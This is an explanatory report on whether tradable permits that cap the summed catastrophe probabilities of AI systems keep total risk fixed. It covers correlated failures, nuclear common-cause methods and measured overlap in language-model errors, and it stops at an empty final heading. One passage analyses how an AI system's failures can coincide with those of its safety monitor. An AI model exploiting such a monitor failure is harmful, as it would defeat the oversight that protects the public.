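# Can catastrophe probabilities from different AI systems be added and traded one-for-one?

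## One-for-one trading and the four premises behind it

Under cap and trade, an authority caps the total amount of a harmful activity and issues permits that add up to the cap. Each firm must hold enough permits to cover its own activity, and firms can buy and sell permits. The European Union launched the world's largest carbon market on this plan in 2005. Regulators at first issued too many permits, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47 percent, according to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, 2026).

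A regulator could apply the same method to the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. For each AI system, it would accept a figure, called the certified probability, for the probability that the system causes a catastrophe in a stated period, such as a year. The regulator would then cap the sum of these figures across all systems. This sum is the summed risk. Developers would hold tradable permits for their share of it. In a one-for-one trade, the buyer gains exactly as much certified probability as the seller gives up, so the summed risk does not change. But the public cares about the total risk, which is the probability that at least one system causes a catastrophe. One-for-one trading is safe only if it leaves the total risk unchanged too.

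### Why trading lowers the cost of a cap

Trading keeps the cap the same but changes which developers reduce their probabilities to meet it. In an invented example, developers A and B each run a system with a certified catastrophe probability of 0.5 percent a year, and the regulator wants to bring the sum down from 1.0 to 0.6 percentage points. A can lower its probability for $10 million per tenth of a percentage point, perhaps by adding safeguards or restricting who may use the system. B's system is harder to make safe, so the same reduction costs $50 million.

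A rule that orders each developer to cut 0.2 points costs A $20 million and B $100 million. Suppose the regulator instead gives each of them three permits, each allowing 0.1 points of risk, and lets them trade. A cuts 0.4 points for $40 million, keeps one permit and sells two to B, which cuts nothing. The summed risk is 0.6 points, as under the rule, but the total cost falls from $120 million to $40 million. At a price of $30 million a permit, each developer ends up $40 million better off than under the rule. In practice, each further cut usually costs more than the last, and trading stops when the next 0.1-point cut would cost both developers the same. The regulator never has to find out anyone's costs, which is a large part of the appeal.

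### What a permit for 0.1 percentage points would allow

A permit for 0.1 percentage points allows a developer a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe during the stated period. A developer with a system certified at 0.5 percent needs five permits. If it improves its safeguards and the regulator lowers the figure to 0.3 percent, it can sell two.

A probability permit is harder to check than a carbon permit because it covers an estimate rather than a measurable tonne of gas. A year without a catastrophe does little to confirm the estimate, because a system ten times as dangerous as its 0.5 percent certificate would still get through the year safely 95 times in 100. The number therefore has to come from analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one arrangement, in which developers trace the causal steps from a hazard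 to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each route, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with tolerances fixed in advance. Scores on tests of what a model can do are inputs to that analysis, not estimates of risk.

The period a catastrophe probability covers matters as much as the number. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that minimises the probability of catastrophe, and it splits the danger into two parts. State risk builds up every month that a system of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes from training a more capable system, however slowly the developer does it. A system with a state risk of 0.1 percentage points a year adds about one point over a decade, while a training run with a step risk of 0.1 points adds that amount once. A one-year permit treats the two as equal, which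 is right only if the system in use needs a new permit every year.

Limits on risk itself have at least been proposed. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested a monthly risk ceiling. Gan's own model has only one regulated laboratory, so it has no one to trade with.

### The argument in four premises

Each system has a certified probability of catastrophe, *p*, and developer A can sell *t* points to developer B. The argument for allowing one-for-one trades depends on four premises.

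1. Every unit refers to the same harm. A point certified for A's system and a point certified for B's are chances of the same kind of event over the same period.
2. Total risk is the sum of the separate risks.
3. A trade changes only the traders' own risks, by the amounts traded. A's risk falls by *t*, B's rises by *t*, and nobody else's moves.
4. Certified probabilities are accurate, or equally wrong for everyone. Each system's true probability is *k* times its certified one, with the same *k* for all.

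Before the trade, total risk is *k* times the sum of all the *p*'s. The trade subtracts *t* from that sum and adds *t* back, so total risk is unchanged and the regulator has no reason to care which developer holds the permits.

The argument concerns only trades, not whether the cap is right. It still holds if *k* is 3, even though the public then faces three times the risk that the regulator believes it has capped. If a premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and whether a trade makes things worse depends on who sells to whom.

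The first three premises are close to physical facts for carbon dioxide, but they have no such physical basis for probabilities of catastrophe. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, tonnes add up, and a cut at one factory does not change another's emissions.

### Whether every unit refers to the same harm

Legislators, companies and researchers already use several definitions of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risk. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The definition with the highest death toll comes from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts. The table compares these with the definition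 in Gan's model and the thresholds of three developers, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025).

| Definition | People harmed | Damage | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | A single incident |
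| xAI | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe harm" |
| MIT survey | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Also intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms |
| EU Code | No figure | No figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
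| Gan's model | No figure | No figure | Permanent loss of human control over AI |

The death thresholds alone differ by up to a factor of 20,000, and the definitions differ in more than strictness. A cyberattack on a power grid that does $5 billion of damage and kills nobody is a catastrophe by xAI's definition but not by OpenAI's or MIT's. An outbreak that kills 200,000 people easily meets OpenAI's threshold, but meets MIT's only if the damage exceeds $100 billion or the intangible harm is vast enough. Neither event counts in Gan's model unless humans lose control of AI in the process.

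A conversion factor between definitions would rescue the premise, but no single factor exists. Imagine that A runs a system whose main danger is cyberattack and B one whose main danger is biological misuse, and that the regulator certifies both at 0.5 percent a year for an incident with more than 50 deaths. Assume that one in 50 such incidents would kill over a million people in A's case, and one in five in B's. Fifty of A's points at the lower line then correspond to one point at the higher line, whereas five of B's do. Now let A sell B 0.2 points. At the 50-death line the sum is still 1.0 points. At the million-death line it rises from 0.11 to 0.146 points, an increase of about a third. (The shares are invented, and the sum assumes that a trade does not alter them.)

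A regulator can formally satisfy the premise by writing one definition into law and certifying every system against it. This is worth doing, and it rules out the crudest mistake, which is to trade probabilities of "severe harm" between companies that define the term differently. But all disasters above the 50-death threshold use up the same permit, however large they are, so the trade from A to B still complies with the single definition. One remedy is to weight each system's probability by the expected severity of the harm, but then the probabilities no longer trade one-for-one.

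The EU Code points towards a different design. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. A developer would then have one limit for cyber offence and another for loss of control, and being below one limit would not obviously excuse exceeding the other. A permit market built on the Code would most naturally have at least four kinds of permit.

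Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring risk. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks of the time that let a company judge its safeguards against those of its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that its own system would add little risk if a rival had developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A point of risk beyond what rivals already impose is a different unit from a point of absolute risk, so the two would not be interchangeable even if both referred to the same death toll.

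### How far anyone states a tolerance in numbers

A regulator would find little in the industry's practice on which to base its unit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies, five of which had published their own safety frameworks. The thresholds in these frameworks were "rarely quantitative", a weakness also reported in earlier editions of the institute's index.

In a study from late 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No developer expressed its tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. On defining a tolerance at all, Meta scored highest with 22 percent of the available marks, followed by OpenAI with 16 percent and xAI with 13 percent. OpenAI's framework is typical of the better ones in that it specifies the size of the harm but not the probability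 of that harm the company would accept, though a permit needs both.

Some of the existing numbers are test scores rather than the catastrophe probabilities that trading requires. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's August 2025 framework required the company's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An auditor could check these thresholds, but nobody has shown how to convert an answer rate of one in 20 into a yearly probability of mass death.

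Experts in the MIT survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, if companies and governments carry on as they are. Each figure covers one type of risk from all the world's AI, so a regulator would have to decide how much of it to attribute to each developer's system before using it to set permits.

A permit market would have to rely on risk estimates more heavily than the literature on risk thresholds recommends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the kind of limit such a market would need, such as a ceiling on how far a system may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. It argues that these limits should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and companies have an incentive to understate their own. It recommends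 that companies use risk thresholds to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then act mainly on evidence about capabilities. In a permit market, the estimate would directly determine how many permits a developer must buy. Developers would have to pay for every tenth of a point, which would strengthen their incentive to understate the risk.

### Christoph's proposal to trade compute

Christoph's proposal avoids the missing unit by basing permits on the amount of computation (compute), which regulators can already count. A regulator would use compute and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would obtain permits for units of compute and could trade them. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

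He chose compute because outsiders can verify it. Cloud providers already meter and bill it down to an hour's use of a single chip, whereas judgements about a model's capabilities are partly subjective. He also concedes that compute is not harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make this objection more strongly, arguing that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk and that training compute is an even less direct one. They support using compute as a first filter, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but reject it as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead.

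The proposal's risk multiplier is meant to close that gap. Independent evaluations would scale each developer's permit requirement, so that developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Christoph gives no numbers, but suppose A has a multiplier of 0.8 and B has one of 1.5. For a training run of 100 units of compute, A would need 80 permits and B would need 150. If A cancels its run and sells its 80 permits to B, B can use them for only about 53 units of compute. The permits trade one-for-one, but the amount of compute each permit covers depends on the developer's assessed risk.

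Other cap-and-trade schemes for AI also do not cap or trade probabilities. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of robots and compute and auction tradable permits. The scheme in Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) is meant to promote efficiency and sustainability.

Of these schemes, Christoph's comes closest to a market in risk, and how close depends on the multiplier. If the multiplier is a rough reward for good practice, the cap limits compute, and nobody can say what total probability of catastrophe corresponds to that limit. If evaluators could set the multiplier in proportion to each run's probability of catastrophe per unit of compute, then compute times multiplier would be proportional to the run's probability of catastrophe, and developers would in effect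 be trading certified probability. The cap would then hold total risk steady only if total risk is the sum of the separate risks, trades don't change other developers' risks, and the evaluators' errors are the same for everyone.

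## Adding probabilities when failures are independent or correlated

The second premise, that total risk is the sum of the separate risks, cannot be true in general, because separate probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent. For example, experts in the MIT survey rated 18 types of AI risk at 10 percent or more each, which adds up to at least 180 percent. A permit market would work with much smaller numbers, so the important questions there are how much the sum differs from total risk and whether a trade can change that difference.

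### How far the sum can be from total risk

Imagine a list of every way the coming year could go, with a probability for each. The probability that system A causes a catastrophe is the combined weight of all the futures in which it does so, and the same holds for system B. Adding the two figures counts some futures twice, namely those in which both systems cause a catastrophe. Total risk counts them once. The sum is therefore never below total risk, a result that mathematicians call the union bound. Total risk also cannot be lower than the probability of the single most dangerous system. For systems with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, this gives

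largest *p* ≤ total risk ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>

however the failures are related. Total risk reaches the upper limit when no two systems ever fail in the same period. It falls to the lower limit when the other systems fail only in futures where the most dangerous one fails too.

Independence lies between these extremes. Two failures are independent if news of one would not change the probability of the other. The chance that every system gets through the period safely is then the product of their separate chances, so

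total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>).

The table applies both formulas to five systems with equal probabilities.

| Probability of each system | Summed risk | Total risk if independent | Lowest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.499% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 25% | 22.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 67% | 20% |

If five systems each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, adding the probabilities gives a total risk of 5 percent. That is only 0.1 points too high if failures are independent, but it can be four points too high if the systems tend to fail together, because the total can then be as low as 1 percent. If a failure of one system makes failures of the others less likely, the total can rise above the independent figure of 4.9 percent, but not above 5 percent.

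Even when failures are independent, a one-for-one trade changes total risk, though only slightly if the probabilities are small. For two systems with probabilities *a* and *b*, total risk is *a* + *b* − *ab*. A trade keeps *a* + *b* fixed but changes *ab*, which is largest when *a* and *b* are equal. Total risk therefore rises as trading concentrates the risk in one system. If each system has a probability of 0.5 percent, the total is 0.9975 percent, and it rises to 1 percent if one sells its whole share to the other. With 20 percent each, the same trade raises the total from 36 to 40 percent.

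A regulator could remove this error by replacing each system's probability *p* with −ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn products into sums, so if failures are independent, the converted figures add up exactly to −ln(1 − total risk). A probability of 1 percent barely changes, to 0.01005, but 20 percent becomes 0.223 and 50 percent becomes 0.693. In the trade between two systems at 20 percent, A would sell its 0.223 units to B. B would then have 0.446 units, which convert back to 36 percent, the same total risk as before the trade.

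For risks of around 1 percent, the conversion is hardly worth doing, since no certificate will be accurate to a few thousandths of a point. It also doesn't account for correlation. If no two of the five systems at 20 percent could fail in the same year, total risk would be 100 percent, but the sum of the converted figures would still imply 67 percent.

### The risk contracts debate of 2016

People already disagreed about whether to add or multiply catastrophe probabilities when SquirrelInHell, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed a market in them in September 2016. *Risk Contracts*, subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World", described contracts that would work like carbon permits, except that each would carry a chance of destroying the world. Anyone who bought a large enough budget could run a dangerous experiment.

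In SquirrelInHell's example, a holder starts with a budget of five chances in a trillion. For each action, or set of correlated actions, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world, "using simple subtraction unless correlation between actions is very high". This is a version of the second premise with an exception for high correlation, but the post does not explain how to calculate what to subtract in that case.

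Trades under these contracts are not one-for-one, because before a transfer the seller must also deduct from its own allowance the probability that the buyer will break the contract. A breach counts as if it had destroyed the world. A seller with five chances in a trillion could therefore deal only with buyers whose chance of cheating was smaller than that. Nobody could be that sure of a human buyer, so the rule would stop almost all trade between people. SquirrelInHell thought AI was a special case because whoever builds a new AI system has some control over whether it will keep its contract.

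The post then considers a chain of AI systems, each of which builds the next and gives it a fixed fraction of its budget. If the fraction is a half and one unit of safety work halves the risk, the tenth system needs ten units of work and the first ten systems together need 55. Safety work per system grows linearly, and the total grows with the square of the number of systems.

One commenter objected to the subtraction because the amount subtracted for the same behaviour would depend on how it was described. In the commenter's example, someone plays Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder before each pull. If each pull is subtracted separately, seven pulls use 7/6 of a full budget, which is more than certain death would use. If all seven are subtracted as a single event, they use 1 − (5/6)<sup>7</sup>, or about 72 percent.

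SquirrelInHell replied that the effect is negligible when probabilities are small, which is true for the suggested budgets. One reply proposes an allowance of 10<sup>−15</sup> per living person, or 7.5 chances in a million for 7.5 billion people. If the risks were independent, this sum would overstate total risk by less than three chances in a hundred billion. The logarithmic unit also resolves the objection for risks of any size, since each pull counts as 0.182 and seven count as 1.276, whether the player reports them separately or together.

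The same commenter argued that a risk budget should renew itself after survival. On Thursday, a plan to drive to the cinema on Friday carries a small risk of death. By Saturday the driver is safely home, and Friday's risk no longer threatens any of the future. SquirrelInHell answered that the budget should shrink by the share of all possible futures that the holder's actions have ruined, which still includes the futures in which the driver died, even after a safe trip.

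Both calculations are correct, but they measure risk from different dates. Before the first trigger pull, the chance that the second causes catastrophe is a sixth of the remaining five-sixths, or 5/36, and the chance for the third is smaller still. The chances for seven pulls add up to 72 percent. SquirrelInHell's definition of the budget therefore requires multiplication, and subtraction is a shortcut that works for small risks.

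One-year permits would be designed to renew each year, so the risk they allow would accumulate. If each year's risk is independent of the others, an annual cap of 1 percent allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. To hold the chance over a century to 10 percent, the regulator would need an annual cap of about 0.105 percent. This accumulation affects the level of the cap but not trades within a year.

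The commenter preferred to drop budgets and let people weigh each risk against its benefits. SquirrelInHell replied that many people acting separately might each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world as reasonable in return for a huge personal gain. If a thousand of them did so independently, the chance of destruction would be 63 percent. This supports capping the sum of the probabilities, but it does not show that every trade under the cap is harmless.

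### Ord on combining large risks

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the same arithmetic in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He compares dangers by how much each contributes to the overall risk. The encyclopaedia entry *Total existential risk* explains that this assumes existential catastrophes differ in probability but hardly in severity. Human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation may not be equally bad, but on this view both are so much worse than a flourishing future that the difference between them is minor. Ord can therefore assume something close to the first premise, but a regulator whose threshold is 50 deaths cannot.

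Appendix D of the book describes odd effects of combining risks. Removing one of several large risks lowers the total by less than that risk's probability, because the others may still cause the catastrophe. With five independent risks of 20 percent each, removing the first lowers the total by eight percentage points, from 67 to 59 percent, while removing the last remaining risk lowers it by the full 20 points.

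When failures are independent, cutting a percentage point from a large risk also lowers total risk more than cutting a point from a small one. Suppose one system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another, independently, has a 1 percent chance. Total risk is 20.8 percent. Cutting a point from the larger risk lowers the total by 0.99 points, while cutting a point from the smaller one lowers it by 0.8. A regulator that let the two trade one-for-one would treat these cuts as equal, even though the first reduces total risk by 24 percent more than the second.

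Ord notes that these effects become very small when all the risks are close to zero. If the larger risk were 1 percent and the smaller 0.5 percent, cutting the larger would be worth only half a percent more than cutting the smaller by the same amount.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* treats risks as nearly independent hazards that each add to the total. Ord does discuss overlapping risks, but the objection applies to any method that estimates risks one at a time and combines them afterwards. The combined figure can be no more accurate than the estimator's knowledge of the overlap. Certificates for individual AI systems would omit the overlap unless the regulator asked for it.

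### Common causes in nuclear engineering

Engineers have had to measure the overlap between failures for decades, because safety equipment often comes in duplicate. If two backup pumps each have a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail about once in every 10,000 times they are needed. The second pump gives much less protection if both pumps contain valves from the same faulty batch. The faulty batch is a common cause, meaning a single fault or event that can make several systems fail together. A shared design, maintenance crew or damp room can also be a common cause.

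The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify common-cause failures. It attributes a share, beta, of each component's failure probability to the common cause and the rest to faults specific to that component. The model assumes that the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual.

With a beta of 0.1, each pump has a 0.1 percent chance of failing from the common cause and a 0.9 percent chance of failing alone. The probability that both fail is then about 0.108 percent, almost 11 times the figure for independent pumps. This makes a backup much less useful, which is what engineers usually worry about. But the probability that at least one fails drops slightly, from 1.99 to 1.89 percent. A regulator that counts catastrophes by whether at least one system causes one would use this second probability for total risk.

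Whole reactors can also fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that for many years analysts often represented the risk of a site with several reactors by adding up the risks of the individual reactors or combining them in some other simplistic way. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and led to meltdowns in three of its reactors. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) states that the accident "underlined the need" to study accident sequences that involve several reactors at once.

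The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since carried out such a study for a site with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) describe the method in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*. They measure risk by core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's core is damaged. Adding the two reactors' frequencies overstates the frequency of accidents at the site because it counts an accident at both reactors twice.

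To find the overlap, the analysts first listed events that could disturb both reactors, such as the loss of outside power, an earthquake, high winds, certain fires or the loss of cooling water. They then looked for shared equipment, identical components, common procedures and ways for an accident to spread. For each accident sequence, they took the frequency at one reactor and multiplied it by the share of triggering events that affect both. They multiplied the result by the chance that the second reactor would follow the first, which is

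*c* + *q* − *cq*.

Here *q* is the chance that the trigger would damage the second reactor's core anyway, and *c*, the coupling factor, is the chance that the failure at the first reactor also occurs at the second. The analysts set *c* at 0.2 for most common-cause failures, and at 1.0 for failures in very large groups of components and for some operator actions.

In an invented example, a sequence damages each reactor once in 100,000 years, its trigger always affects both, and *q* is one in a thousand. Adding the two reactors' frequencies gives two accidents in 100,000 years. With a coupling factor of 0.2, this counts about 0.2 accidents twice, so the site suffers core damage about 1.8 times in 100,000 years. With a coupling factor of 1.0, the reactors always fail together, so the site suffers core damage once in 100,000 years, half the sum.

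The values of 0.2 and 1.0 are deliberately cautious because records of real common-cause failures are scarce. They exaggerate the chance of a double accident, which is the safe direction for a study of double accidents. A permit regulator who exaggerated the overlap in the same way would underestimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. The cautious assumption for the regulator is that the systems' failures overlap little.

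Shared features can also reduce risk. Cooper and Kuritzky note that the two reactors use the same training and procedures, and that specialists generally believe this helps. A good procedure used at both reactors makes each less likely to fail, even if a flaw in it would affect both.

### Three AI systems, two of which share a cause

An invented example shows how a common cause affects trades in probability permits. Developers A, B and C each run an AI system with a certified 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and all three figures are accurate. A's and B's systems share a weakness, perhaps because both use the same underlying model. Each year there is a 0.8 percent chance that someone exploits it, in which case both systems cause a catastrophe. Each also has a 0.2 percent chance of causing one for reasons specific to that system. In the beta-factor model, A and B would have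 a beta of 0.8. C's system is independent of both.

Summed risk is 3 percent. Total risk is about 2.2 percent, which consists of 0.8 points for the shared cause, 0.2 each for A's and B's own faults and 1.0 for C. (The exact figure is 2.18 percent, as these causes can coincide.)

If C now shuts down its system and sells its permits to A, A can use them to run a second system much like its first, with the same shared weakness and another 0.2 percent risk of its own. The summed risk is still 3 percent. But the shutdown removes a full percentage point of risk, while A's new system adds only 0.2 points because the shared weakness was already there. Total risk therefore falls to about 1.4 percent.

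Suppose instead that B shuts down and sells its permits to C, which adds a second system that fails independently of the others. B's exit lowers total risk by only 0.2 percentage points, because A's system still has the weakness the two shared. C's new system adds one point, so total risk rises to about 3.0 percent, although the sum of the individual probabilities again stays the same.

Both trades are one-for-one and would pass a check that each system's permits match its certified probability, but the second raises total risk by more than a third. B and C differ in their marginal contribution, the amount by which total risk would fall if one system were withdrawn and the others stayed. This is 0.2 percentage points for B and 1.0 for C, so their permits could not trade one-for-one in a market that tracked total risk.

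The size of the effect depends on how much of the systems' risk comes from a shared cause. If the shared cause accounted for only 0.2 of each percentage point, in line with the commission's coupling factor for most common-cause failures, total risk would start at about 2.8 percent. C's sale to A would lower it to 2.6 percent, and B's sale to C would raise it to 3.0 percent.

A trade can even turn a safety improvement into an increase in risk. Suppose A and B in the original example completely repair their shared weakness. Total risk falls by 0.8 percentage points, from 2.2 to 1.4 percent. But the regulator lowers both certificates by 0.8 points, which frees 1.6 points' worth of permits, twice the reduction in total risk. If A and B sell these permits to developers of new, independent systems, total risk rises to about 3.0 percent.

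### What a cap on the sum still guarantees

None of these trades took total risk above 3 percent. As long as certified probabilities are accurate and one developer's conduct does not change another's risk, the union bound ensures that a cap on summed risk also caps total risk. Regulators can apply the cap without knowing who shares what with whom. The guarantee also holds if certificates overstate the risk. This gives some support to SquirrelInHell's reply to people who doubted that anyone could measure such risks: "It's enough to use upper bounds." It is much less certain that anyone can establish upper bounds for AI systems.

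One-for-one trades can therefore be tolerable even though they can change total risk. A regulator that thinks the public should bear at most a 3 percent risk can let developers trade freely under that limit. It must accept that the actual risk may be anywhere from the largest single probability to 3 percent, and that this risk will change even when the permit count does not.

The guarantee can be wasteful when failures are correlated. If ten systems each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and all depended on the same single weakness, total risk would be 1 percent but the sum would be 10 percent. To meet a cap of 5 percent, developers might shut down half the systems without making the public any safer. Repairing the weakness would do far more, but a cap on the sum does not in itself encourage developers to pay for the repair together.

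If the regulator loosens the cap to account for correlation, the new cap is safe only while the correlation lasts, and permit trading can remove it. Suppose the regulator in the three-system example sees that total risk is only 2.2 percent, considers 3 percent acceptable, and issues permits for another 0.8 points. If an independent system takes these up, the sum is 3.8 percent and total risk is 3.0 percent, as intended. If B then sells to C as before, total risk rises to about 3.8 percent.

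### When the regulator counts something else

Total risk, as defined so far, treats a year with one catastrophe and a year with three as equally bad. This is reasonable for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because each can happen only once. It makes less sense for the lower thresholds in use. Under SB 53, an incident with 60 deaths would qualify as a catastrophe, and two such incidents are worse than one.

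A regulator that cares about the number of catastrophes can add probabilities without error, because the expected number of systems that fail in a year is the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes how often several systems fail in the same year, but not the average number of failures. The following table shows this for the three-system example.

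| Arrangement | Summed risk | At least one system fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share a weakness, C is independent | 3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| C has closed, A runs a second similar system | 3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| B has closed, C runs a second independent system | 3% | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

Apart from rounding, the last three figures in every row add up to 3 percent. A one-for-one trade moves probability between the columns without changing the total. The sale from B to C looked harmful when only the first catastrophe counted, but it also made it far less likely that two systems fail in the same year.

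Expected harm also adds up regardless of correlation, as long as the harm from each failure does not depend on the others. Suppose every failure would kill a million people. Each system with a 1 percent annual probability of failure then accounts for 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the three together account for 30,000 in every row of the table. If failures differ in severity, their probabilities can still be added after weighting each by its severity. The second premise is therefore close to true for a regulator that wants to limit average losses.

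Two disasters may do more harm together than they would separately. OECD NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* describes how nuclear regulators recognised after Fukushima that accidents at several reactors can strain the equipment and emergency services they share. A country hit by an engineered epidemic and a power grid collapse in the same month would have a similar difficulty. Suppose that one failure alone kills a million people, but two together kill three million. If two independent systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, expected deaths are about 20,100 a year. If the two always fail together, expected deaths rise to 30,000, even though the chance of any catastrophe falls by almost half.

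Some people would prefer separate disasters to a combined one even if the expected number of deaths were the same, which economists call catastrophe aversion. They would choose, for example, a 2 percent chance of a million deaths over a 1 percent chance of two million. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion always conflicts with risk equity, the wish to spread risk evenly across people, but his proof assumed that individual risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the result to dependent risks and derives conditions under which more correlation makes a situation more catastrophic. In the three-system example, a catastrophe-averse regulator would object to C's sale to A. The sale lowers total risk to 1.4 percent but raises the chance that all three systems fail together from 0.008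 to 0.8 percent.

Correlation is most dangerous when a catastrophe requires several systems to fail together. For example, an AI system might do harm only if a second system that monitors it also fails. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if the failures are independent and 10 percent if they are fully correlated. A shared weakness lowers the risk, however, when either failure alone is enough to cause a catastrophe.

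*What are the odds?* (2025) objects to an estimate of existential risk from AI that relies on four layers of protection. If some layers depend on one another, the failure of one may remove another, so there may in effect be only two. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the layers instead form two independent pairs, and both layers in a pair always fail together, all four would fail once in 100 cases.

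Correlation between a system's failures and its monitor's can also cause a cap on summed risk to be breached. An assessor who assumes the two are independent would certify the system at 1 percent when its true probability of causing a catastrophe is 10 percent. The union bound is still valid, but it applies to the true probabilities, not the certified ones. Ignoring correlation between separately dangerous systems makes the sum too high, whereas ignoring it between a system and its safeguards makes the certified probabilities too low, which no rule for adding them can correct.

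## Evidence that different AI systems fail together

The effect of a one-for-one trade on total risk depends on how much of each system's risk comes from a shared cause. Nobody has measured this share for AI catastrophes, because none are on record. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary mistakes on tests, research on how training spreads flaws, and a group of incidents in 2026 in which one contractor's error affected models from four companies.

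### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

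Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the average pair matched on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

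Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the Helm questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because one appears to be built on the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87 percent, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's matching rate by only 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. By the Helm estimates, if both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they match about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A regulator therefore could not assume that systems from different companies fail independently, or that the overlap will shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues caution,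 however, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose the same one for that reason.

The 60 percent figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. Total risk depends on how often both fail, so the figure can't be used to estimate the shared part of AI risk. Two models could fail on the same questions and choose different wrong answers every time.

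Kim and colleagues' résumé data come closer to measuring how often different systems fail together. They simulated job markets in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When language models did the ranking, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

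### Shared errors in forecasts

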